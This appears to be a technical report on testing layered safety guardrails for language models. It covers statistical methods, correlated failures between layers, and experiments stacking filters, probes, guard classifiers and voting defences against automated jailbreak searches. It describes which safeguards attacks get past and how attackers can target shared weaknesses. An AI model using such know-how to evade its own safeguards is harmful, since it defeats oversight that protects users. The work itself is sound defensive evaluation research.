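Tests should compare systems at matched operating points, meaning thresholds that give them the same false refusal rate. In the invented bundle, the tester would lower A's threshold until its false refusal rate rose from 2% to the pair's 6% before running the attacks. If A's attack success rate then fell to 0.07, below the pair's 0.10, adding B would make the system less safe against these attacks at the same false refusal rate. The tester should set the thresholds on one set of harmless requests and check the refusal rates on another, since the same threshold may produce different rates on different sets. Alternatively, they can test each system at many thresholds and plot attack success against false refusals, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one setting.

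*SoK* reports attack success and false refusals for each guardrail but doesn't compare the guardrails at the same rate of false refusals. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of the requests in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that seem toxic. Ranking by attack success alone would partly reward that kind of strictness. *SoK* instead ranks the guardrails by the average of five scores, but few developers would agree with giving extra GPU memory the same weight as attack success.

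The remaining components may also need retuning. If a developer chose A's threshold with B in place, A may be too lenient on its own. Removing B without retuning A shows what would happen if B suddenly failed. Removing B and then retuning A shows whether the developer could build an equally good product without B, which is usually more useful for deciding whether to keep it. Both versions should get the same amount of tuning, or the test will repeat the mistake Melis and colleagues uncovered.

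Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Repeating each attack helps, but it is a mistake to count 100 answers to each of 50 attacks as 5,000 independent attempts. Krishnamachari calls this pseudoreplication and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million experiments. The safest approach is to calculate one success rate per attack, or per family of similar attacks, and treat those rates as the data. Mixing the order of the configurations also helps, so that a change in an outside service partway through the test doesn't affect only one of them.

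Errors by the grader, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can make a layer's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of successful attacks but also counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If a layer cuts the true rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to about 9.3%, so the layer halves the true rate but appears to cut it by less than a third. The measured effect also depends on how success is defined. In *SoK*, a model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. A layer that turned every 5 into a 4 would appear to stop every attack.

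Those errors are more serious if they differ between configurations. For example, a layer that makes the model's answers vaguer may cause the grader to misjudge them more often. People should therefore check a sample of answers from every configuration without knowing which configuration produced each answer.

Attackers should have the same chance to adapt to each configuration. If they develop their attacks against the bare model, a new layer may look better than it is, because nobody has tried to get past it. If they develop them against the full bundle, the successful attacks already get past every layer, so removing one may appear to do no harm. *SoK* mixes these conditions. Some of its attacks are fixed lists, others target the model but not the guardrail, and three adapt to the whole system. The tester should also vary the order in which attackers see the configurations, because what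 they learn from one can help them with the next.

### A grid of 48 guardrail configurations

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (December 2025), Abdulkadir tested every combination of a few safeguards on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model. The system prompt could include any of four safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against writing malware. A classifier that scored each exchange for harm was set to off, "mild" or "strict". The mild filter replaced answers that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, and the strict filter replaced those that scored 0.8 or more, so the mild filter blocked more despite its name. Abdulkadir ran each of the 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests.

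Without any safety instructions, the strict filter cut the malware success rate from 48% to 38%, a result that the paper highlights. Averaged over the combinations of instructions, the rate fell only from 50% to about 47%. A developer who tested the filter in just one setting could have badly overestimated its effect. Averaging also gives a fuller test of the instructions. With the filter off, the eight configurations with the more general instruction against malware had an average malware success rate of 51%, compared with 49% for the eight without it.

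Some of the variation is clearly chance. The mild filter blocks everything that the strict one blocks, so on identical answers, malware success should be no higher with the mild filter. Yet without safety instructions, it was 44% with the mild filter and 38% with the strict one. The model wrote new answers for each configuration, and with only 50 requests, chance differences in a few answers can produce a gap of this size.

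The grader is a bigger problem, because Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter answers and to grade them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the measurements would share any blind spot, but the results suggest a worse problem. The mild filter replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, so very few answers should still count as harmful, but the measured jailbreak success rate with this filter was between 88% and 90%. If the grader used the usual cut-off of 0.5, it must have counted the refusals as harmful, which is possible because the classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer.

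For harmless requests, Abdulkadir measured how often the classifier judged the final response harmful. Without safety instructions, this rate fell from 42% with no filter to 22% with the mild filter. It fell because the filter replaced answers to harmless requests with refusals, so the real false refusal rate probably went up. The study is a good example of how to lay out a factorial test, but its figures can't show which guardrails are worth using.

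### Pairing the attempts

When a tester runs the same attacks with and without a layer, most of them usually have the same outcome both times. Those attacks say nothing about whether the layer reduces attack success. McNemar's test, which Krishnamachari recommends for comparing two systems on the same examples, therefore uses only the attacks whose outcome changes. Here are invented results for 1,000 attempts:

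| | Succeeds with the layer | Fails with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the layer | 60 | 30 |
| Fails without the layer | 12 | 898 |

Of the 42 attempts whose outcome changed, 30 succeeded only without the layer and 12 succeeded only with it. If the layer made no difference, each of the 42 would be equally likely to be in either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.008. This *p*-value is fairly strong evidence that the layer helps.

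The layer reduces attack success from 9.0% to 7.2%, a difference of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.1 points). If the tester had treated the paired results as two separate groups of 1,000, the *p*-value would have been about 0.14, and they might have concluded that the layer had no clear effect.

Chance variation in the model's answers can explain why 12 attacks succeed only with the layer, and so can a layer that changes the prompt. If the layer is an output filter that can only block answers, the tester should be able to avoid such cases by recording the model's answers and applying the filter to them.

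McNemar's test still assumes that the attempts are independent. If 20 of the 30 are rewordings of one attack, the evidence is much weaker than the *p*-value suggests. If the tester runs a separate test for each layer, a simple correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With seven layers, each test would need a *p*-value below about 0.007, and this result would narrowly miss that threshold.

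Pairing results is harder when attackers adapt, because they will write different prompts for each configuration. The tester can still pair results by harmful goal and give attackers the same amount of time to pursue each goal with and without the layer.

### The cost of rare failures

With independent attempts, the number needed in each arm to distinguish attack success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is about

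*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. To distinguish a failure rate of 3% from one of 2%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 attempts per arm. The less often a system already fails, the more attempts it takes to show that another layer reduces failures by the same proportion. Detecting a cut of a third from 30% to 20% requires only about 290 attempts per arm, while detecting one from 0.3% to 0.2% requires about 39,000.

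Pairing can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the extreme case where a layer stops a third of the successful attacks and causes no new ones, McNemar's test needs only about 800 attempts to detect a fall in the attack success rate from 3% to 2%.

Showing that a layer can safely be removed takes even more data. Suppose attack success is 3% both with and without the layer, in separate groups of 1,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.5 percentage points either way, so removing the layer might raise the true rate from 3% to 4.5%. Krishnamachari recommends choosing the largest acceptable loss before the test and claiming no important difference only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. If the developer will accept a rise of half a percentage point, a test with two independent groups needs about 18,000 attempts in each for 80%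 power. Even if none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

A full factorial, which tests every combination of layers, can save attempts because each attempt provides information about every layer. Leave-one-out tests of seven layers, with 3,800 attempts on each of the eight systems, would take about 30,000 attempts. A full factorial with 60 attempts on each of the 128 systems would take under 7,700. Half of those systems contain any given layer, so there would be more than 3,800 attempts with the layer and the same number without it. However, this estimates the layer's average effect over all the combinations, including many that nobody would release. Systems with few layers also let more attacks through, which makes a one-point difference harder to detect, and attackers who adapt would have to study 128 systems instead of eight.

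## When does a second safeguard stop what the first one misses?

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives the miss rate of the pair only if their misses are unrelated. In that case, a layer that misses 10% of attacks and another that misses 20% would together miss 2%. Decades of research on redundant systems suggest that misses are rarely unrelated, so testing each layer alone is not a reliable substitute for testing them together, even though joint testing takes many attempts.

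### The joint failure rate

Suppose two layers check the same input, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. Let *M*₁ be 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it doesn't, and define *M*₂ the same way for the second. The averages of *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of *M*₁ × *M*₂ is the joint failure rate, the share of attacks that both layers miss. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the joint failure rate is *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂.

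The correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. If the misses are independent, *ρ* is zero and the pair's miss rate is 0.02. If *ρ* is 0.5, the pair's miss rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. The first layer alone has a miss rate of 0.10, so the second layer lowers the miss rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 8 if the misses were independent.

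The second layer's marginal contribution depends on what it catches among the first layer's misses. Here are three possible partners for a layer that misses 10% of attacks:

| Second layer's miss rate alone | Correlation with the first layer | Share of the first layer's misses it catches | Pair's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 0 | 60% | 4% |

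A developer who looked only at the first column would choose one of the layers that miss 20%, and might end up with the worst of the three pairs. This problem occurred in Karne's test of Qwen3Guard, where the monitor missed a larger share of the requests the model answered than you would expect from its overall score.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the correlation can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. For miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20, its maximum is about 0.67, because the share of inputs that both layers miss can't exceed the share that the first one misses. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore about three-quarters of the maximum for this pair, and comparing correlations between pairs with different miss rates can be misleading. The formula also assumes that both layers check the same input, which isn't true if the first layer alters the prompt before passing it on.

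### Some inputs are hard for every detector

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if they share no code, training data or method, because some attacks are hard for any detector to recognise. The mathematics of these shared misses comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system usually takes a majority vote. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to the 1970s and reports that cheap code from language models has revived interest in it.

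Programs written separately are unlikely to fail independently, although engineers hoped they would. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses two coins to show why. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and neither coin affects the other. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, the chance of two tails is (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the chance would be 0.5² = 0.25 if the results were independent. A tail on the first coin makes a tail on the second more likely because it suggests that the condition favours tails.

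The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of ordinary attacks and 82% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses on any given attack are independent, about 6.8% of attacks get past both (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²). Multiplying the overall miss rates would give only 1%.

In general, let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs that different teams write independently both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

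joint failure rate = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens, so programs almost never fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With varying difficulty, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

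Adding programs to a majority vote can make the result worse, because if most programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. Safeguards, by contrast, usually block a request if any one layer flags it, so an extra layer that only checks and blocks can't increase the number of missed attacks, although it can increase false refusals.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to methods of finding software faults, which are closer to AI safeguards because they also detect things. If a method misses a fault, the fault is probably hard to find that way, so running the same method again is more likely than usual to miss it too. Likewise, a developer who adds a second classifier much like the first should expect it to add less protection than the first did.

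### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simulated anti-missile system from the same specification, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its output with a trusted reference program's. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

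More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Programs from both universities failed together, so bad habits learned from the same teachers can't fully explain the shared failures.

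Some of the shared mistakes came from ordinary gaps in understanding. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that compilers and tests may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones.

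Their counts also show that a program's own failure rate is a poor guide to its value as a backup. Program 8 failed 323 times. Program 20 failed 936 times, including on every case where program 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it failed on only 36 of the cases where program 8 failed. If a system could always select the correct output from the two programs, adding program 22 would have prevented 287 of program 8's 323 failures.

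Redundancy still helped on average. Three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for a single program. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process rather than proper N-version programming, that the programs had been tested too little, and that a later UCLA experiment had found very few identical faults.

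Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of cases, although the cases may have been deliberately difficult. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the later UCLA experiment had not tested whether programs failed together more often than chance would predict.

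The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's result comes from a NASA-led group that repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one UCLA favoured. That group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, and they accepted that N-version programming might still be worthwhile.

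### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let teams use different methods, so an input can be hard for one team and easy for another. The probability that both versions fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between how hard each input is for one team and for the other. That covariance can be negative, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

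In this invented example, half of all attacks are type 1 and half are type 2. Layers X and Y are candidates for the second layer. Within each type, the layers miss attacks independently of each other.

| Miss rate | Type 1 | Type 2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Layer X | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| Layer Y | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| First layer with X | 0.76% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
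| First layer with Y | 0.04% | 6.84% | 3.44% |

X and Y have the same overall score, but the pair with Y misses six times as many attacks as the pair with X. If the safeguards in each pair missed attacks independently, both pairs would miss 2% of attacks.

Misses may also be correlated within a type of attack. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives an upper limit on the pair's miss rate that holds even then. The limit is the lower of the two layers' miss rates for each type of attack, averaged over the types. With X the limit is 2%, so the pair is certain to beat the first layer alone on this mix of attacks. With Y it is 10%, so Y might add nothing. A developer can calculate the limit by testing each layer separately and recording the results by type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins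 to computer networks, often reported only averages.

There is little evidence that negative correlation is common. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment that produced it, but the researchers had planted errors in the programs, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case contrived. In Knight and Leveson's data the correlation was positive. Gains may be easier to get with detectors than with whole programs, because people often know which faults or attacks a detector is good at finding.

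How much two layers stop together depends on both how good each one is and how much their weaknesses differ. A layer with very different weaknesses from the first can be so poor that another good layer like the first would be a better choice. But two mediocre layers with complementary weaknesses can stop more than the two that are best individually.

### Independence in safety engineering

Chemical plants have a formal test for whether safeguards are independent. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply that by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. If cooling fails once every ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year, or one every 10,000 years.

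A safeguard counts in this calculation only if it is an independent protection layer. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself, whatever started the event and whether or not the other layers have failed. Engineers must also be able to check that it works. An alarm that uses the same temperature sensor as the cooling control does not count if a fault in that sensor caused the cooling to fail.

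The probe and the larger classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built would not count as two independent layers, because the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't send to it.

Passing the plant engineers' test rules out the obvious shared causes, but it doesn't make the correlation zero. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the difficulty argument to hardware, with variation in operating conditions in place of hard inputs. Two pumps with separate power supplies may still both be more likely to fail on a very hot day.

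Where engineers can't fully separate redundant parts, they often use a beta factor, *β*. This is the share of a part's failures that come from common causes, such as a flood or a maintenance error, which disable all the parts together. If each of two parts fails with probability *p*, then

joint failure rate ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the probability that both parts fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the parts failed independently. The correlation in the earlier formula is about 0.1, nearly the same as *β*.

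Common causes also limit the benefit of adding more parts. A third identical part would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100, whereas it would lower the rate a hundredfold if failures were independent. Reducing *β* to 0.05 would nearly halve the rate for two parts. For AI safeguards, the equivalent might be to replace a second classifier with one that uses different training data and a different base model. Plant engineers can base *β* on records of past equipment failures, but AI developers have much less history to draw on.

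Civil aviation guidelines let a manufacturer use diverse software in place of some standard checks, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the benefit it claims, according to Littlewood and colleagues' review. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Separating teams can therefore introduce new failures while making shared ones less likely.

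### When attackers look for shared weaknesses

The overall miss rates in the table for layers X and Y depend on an even mix of attacks, but attackers choose what they send. An attacker who learned that Y shares the first layer's weakness would send only type 2 attacks, doubling the miss rate of the pair with Y to 6.8%. Against the pair with X, sending just the more successful type would raise the miss rate only from 0.56% to 0.76%.

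Attackers can also search for inputs that both layers miss. A joint failure rate as low as 0.1% may come from a few inputs that get past both layers every time. An attacker who finds one may exploit it intensively until someone fixes the flaw. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what happens afterwards.

How much protection redundancy offers depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an attacker who wants to break into several servers. The work grows with the number of servers if each has its own strong password, but if they all run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into the rest after the first takes hardly any extra effort. Two classifiers built on the same base model could have a similar problem, since a wording that fools one might also fool the other. Gashi, Povyakalo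 and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, later included the attacker's effort in quantitative models of redundant designs.

Some security specialists object that probabilities make no sense for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini answer that attackers know what they intend to do, but the system's owner doesn't and so still faces uncertainty. They concede that these probabilities can be very hard to estimate. Past data may help predict vandalism by large crowds, but it is nearly useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government.

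Attackers who adapt also make correlation harder to measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a tester who attacks two safeguards separately and records which harmful goals succeed against each hasn't measured the joint failure rate, because the prompts are different. A prompt has to read fluently to get past a filter for unnatural text, but fluency doesn't help it get past a classifier that judges meaning. Both safeguards may therefore fail on the same goal even though no single prompt defeats both. Sending identical prompts to both measures the joint failure rate only for those prompts. To learn what an attacker could achieve against the pair, the tester has to have someone attack both safeguards together.

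Layers around a language model also share the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that an input which pushes the model away from its usual refusals may also mislead a probe on its activations or a filter that uses its word probabilities. Their measurements don't establish whether this happens, because no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, and the difficulty of the harmful goals explained much of the correlation.

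## Do stacked safeguards beat the strongest one alone?

Stacked safeguards sometimes beat the strongest one alone, but the gain depends on which safeguards are in the stack and whether attackers can adapt to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and then together, and found that one provided nearly all the protection. The full stack wasn't measurably safer than that safeguard alone, and it refused most of the harmless requests in the test. Other researchers got better results from stacks of safeguards that each worked well, though mostly against attacks that weren't adapted to the stack.

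### Seven safeguards, one at a time

The main experiment protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a model that is easy to attack because nobody can measure how safeguards fail together if they rarely fail.

Two of the safeguards are text filters. The likelihood filter blocks prompts to which the model assigns a low probability, and the odd-text filter looks for strange strings without using a model. Two more are linear probes on the model's activations, one early in the network and one midway through. The guard classifier is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the answer. The refusal prompt is a system prompt that encourages the model to decline harmful requests. The voting defence sends the model several slightly altered copies of the user's prompt, then answers or refuses depending on which the model does more often.

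The researchers used an automated search, which adapted its prompts to each safeguard, to try to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from the model. They repeated this three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They also sent 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.08 |
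| Odd-text filter | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Voting defence | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Guard classifier | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The guard is by far the strongest single component. The voting defence helps a little, and McNemar's test suggests that its effect is real (*p* = 0.0003). The other five safeguards are within the margin of error of the undefended model, but three of them refuse more harmless requests. Each search against a safeguard continued from prompts that the search on the undefended model had already produced, so the two rates of 0.75 don't mean that those safeguards help attackers.

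A safeguard that fails this test may still block other kinds of harmful prompts. The likelihood filter and the middle probe blocked none of the search's prompts, but the filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack, and the probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they weren't disguised.

### Three meanings of "failing together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse when they ask whether safeguards share weaknesses:

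- **Shared vulnerability by behaviour.** An attacker works on each safeguard separately, and the tester checks whether the same harmful behaviours succeed against both.
- **Joint failure on one input.** Both safeguards receive exactly the same prompt, as the formula for the joint failure rate assumes.
- **Failure of the assembled system.** An attacker works on the whole stack at once.

A developer mainly needs to know how often the assembled system fails. The other two quantities can't reliably predict this, partly because some components change the prompt before the next component receives it.

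Shared vulnerability is hard to interpret without a control, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others whatever safeguard is in place. To measure how much correlation this produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times on the undefended model and compared which behaviours it elicited each time. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62.

Correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard. The highest was only 0.026 above the control, which itself varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another. Adjusting for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness, but it doesn't show that they fail independently either. Correlations with the guard were close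 to zero, mainly because it let so little through.

To measure whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, the researchers sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard and to the undefended model. The failures of the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither safeguard blocked any prompts, so the user would have received the undefended model's answer every time. The odd-text filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in such tests, because otherwise a tester could mistake two safeguards that block nothing for two that share a blind spot.

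### Attacking the assembled stacks

The next table compares each assembled stack with its strongest member. The predicted rate is the share of behaviours that succeeded against every member of the stack in separate attacks.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and odd-text filter | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Early probe and middle probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
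| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Odd-text filter and voting defence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| All six without the guard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

None of the four pairs of safeguards beat its stronger member. But the pairs were a weak test of layering, because none included the guard and most of their members had no effect alone. The results show that pairing ineffective safeguards doesn't make them effective, but not whether combining the guard with a second good safeguard would have worked better than the guard alone.

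Six safeguards stacked without the guard had an attack success rate of 0.573, somewhat better than the 0.647 for the voting defence alone, the strongest of the six. If we treat these as separate groups of 300 attempts, the difference falls just short of significance (*p* is about 0.06). The difference in refusals is much clearer, because the six together refused 82% of the harmless requests and the voting defence alone refused 20%. Few developers would accept 62 more refusals per 100 harmless requests for a 7-point drop in attack success that might be partly due to chance.

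Attacks on the full stack of seven safeguards succeeded 7 times in 300 attempts (a rate of 0.023), compared with 9 in 300 (0.030) for the guard alone. If these were the true rates, a tester would need roughly 9,200 independent attempts on each system for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. On these figures, the guard alone is the better product, since it refused 26% of the harmless requests while the stack refused 83%.

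The prediction was too optimistic in every comparison large enough to be conclusive. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it for the pairs. A search that succeeds on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, should succeed in both of two runs on only about 67% of them. A prediction based on two separate attacks on an undefended model would therefore give an attack success rate of about 67% for a pair of safeguards, even though no safeguards were in place. The predictions for three of the four pairs were 65% to 67%.

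False refusals provide better evidence of interaction, because nobody searched for the harmless requests and the results were the same in all three repetitions. Of the 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, so the predicted rate for the stack was 0.60. The stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the refusal prompt and the voting defence, which change how the model generates its answer. The refusal prompt may make the model cautious enough to refuse most of the altered copies that the voting defence sends it, even if it would have answered the original.

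The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, although it would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic than of either set. The thresholds of the filters and probes are part of the problem. The researchers set them to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but at that setting the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts.

### A second model and a second search

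Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was only 0.147. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, compared with 4 of 300 on the guard alone. But the full stack also refused all 500 harmless requests, including the OR-Bench ones, so blocking every attack isn't much of an achievement. A stack of six safeguards without the guard had an attack success rate of 0.063, slightly worse than the 0.053 of its strongest member, the refusal prompt, alone.

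The control was too unstable to use because there were so few successes. The correlations between pairs of runs on the undefended model were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. This seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna until the third run added the two lower figures.

Two safeguards behaved differently on Llama-2 than on Vicuna. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, up from 30 on Vicuna, but nearly all of these would have failed anyway. Karne's monitor likewise mostly flagged requests that the model already refused. The voting defence clearly helped Vicuna when both versions received identical prompts. On Llama-2 it made no difference to one set of prompts, and on another set attack success rose from 42% to 53%, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.09). Voting helps only if small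 alterations to a harmful prompt make the model refuse it. If they make the model comply instead, voting makes a harmful answer more likely.

The second search method, which the researchers used on Vicuna, tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the longer search. It succeeded much less often against the undefended model, at a rate of 0.22. But its success rate against the guard was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the longer search, and extra attempts can't explain that difference.

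Alotaibi and Ahmed consider the guard still useful because 81% of the second method's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison is rough because each search produced its own prompts, but the guard's advantage over no safeguard seems to have shrunk from 71 percentage points to about 3. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the longer search, was now the strongest single component, with an attack success rate of 7%. A developer who had kept only the guard after the first test would have discarded the refusal prompt.

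This is the best argument in the study for using more than one layer, although the table's stack results come only from the longer search. An obvious next experiment is to test whether the refusal prompt and the guard together would resist both searches, and how many more refusals they would cause.

The results come from two small models that were already three years old, one benchmark of 100 behaviours, and single-message attacks. The automated grading is also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 618 responses, deliberately including the hardest to judge, and using these labels raised the attack success rate against each safeguard by up to 6 points. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.03, but it is nearly as large as the gain from stacking six safeguards.

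### Stacks that beat their strongest member

Luo and Han got much better results from layering. They tested safeguards against five kinds of attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured the effect on ordinary answers with three other models. Here are two of their pairs, made from guard models that check either the user's prompt or the finished exchange:

| Safeguard | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
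|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard on input | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on input | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Both on input | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard on output | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on output | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Both on output | 83.7% | −7.4% |

Adding PromptGuard to WildGuard cut the remaining attack success by about a third, with no further loss of answer quality. Every combination that Luo and Han list for a single stage beat its strongest member. This is less surprising for guards that only block, since adding one can't let more of a fixed list of attacks through. The size of the gain is more informative, and it shrinks as more guards are added. Three input guards cut attack success by 94.2%. Adding a fourth increased that reduction to 95.4%, but the loss of answer quality grew from 9.9% to 11.5%.

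These results probably differ from those for Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs mainly because each of these guards works on its own. The attacks were also easier to stop. Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. A gain against these attacks protects against people who reuse known methods, but it may not last against someone who studies the pair of guards.

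On newer models, larger stacks can also refuse many more harmless prompts while stopping only slightly more attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini, PromptGuard and WildGuard on the input cut attack success by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A different set of four guards, two on the input and two on the output, cut attack success by 92.3% and refused 8.0%. The order of components can matter too. When Luo and Han combined two ways of adding safety text to the prompt, attack success fell by 21.9% in one order and by 30.5% in the other.

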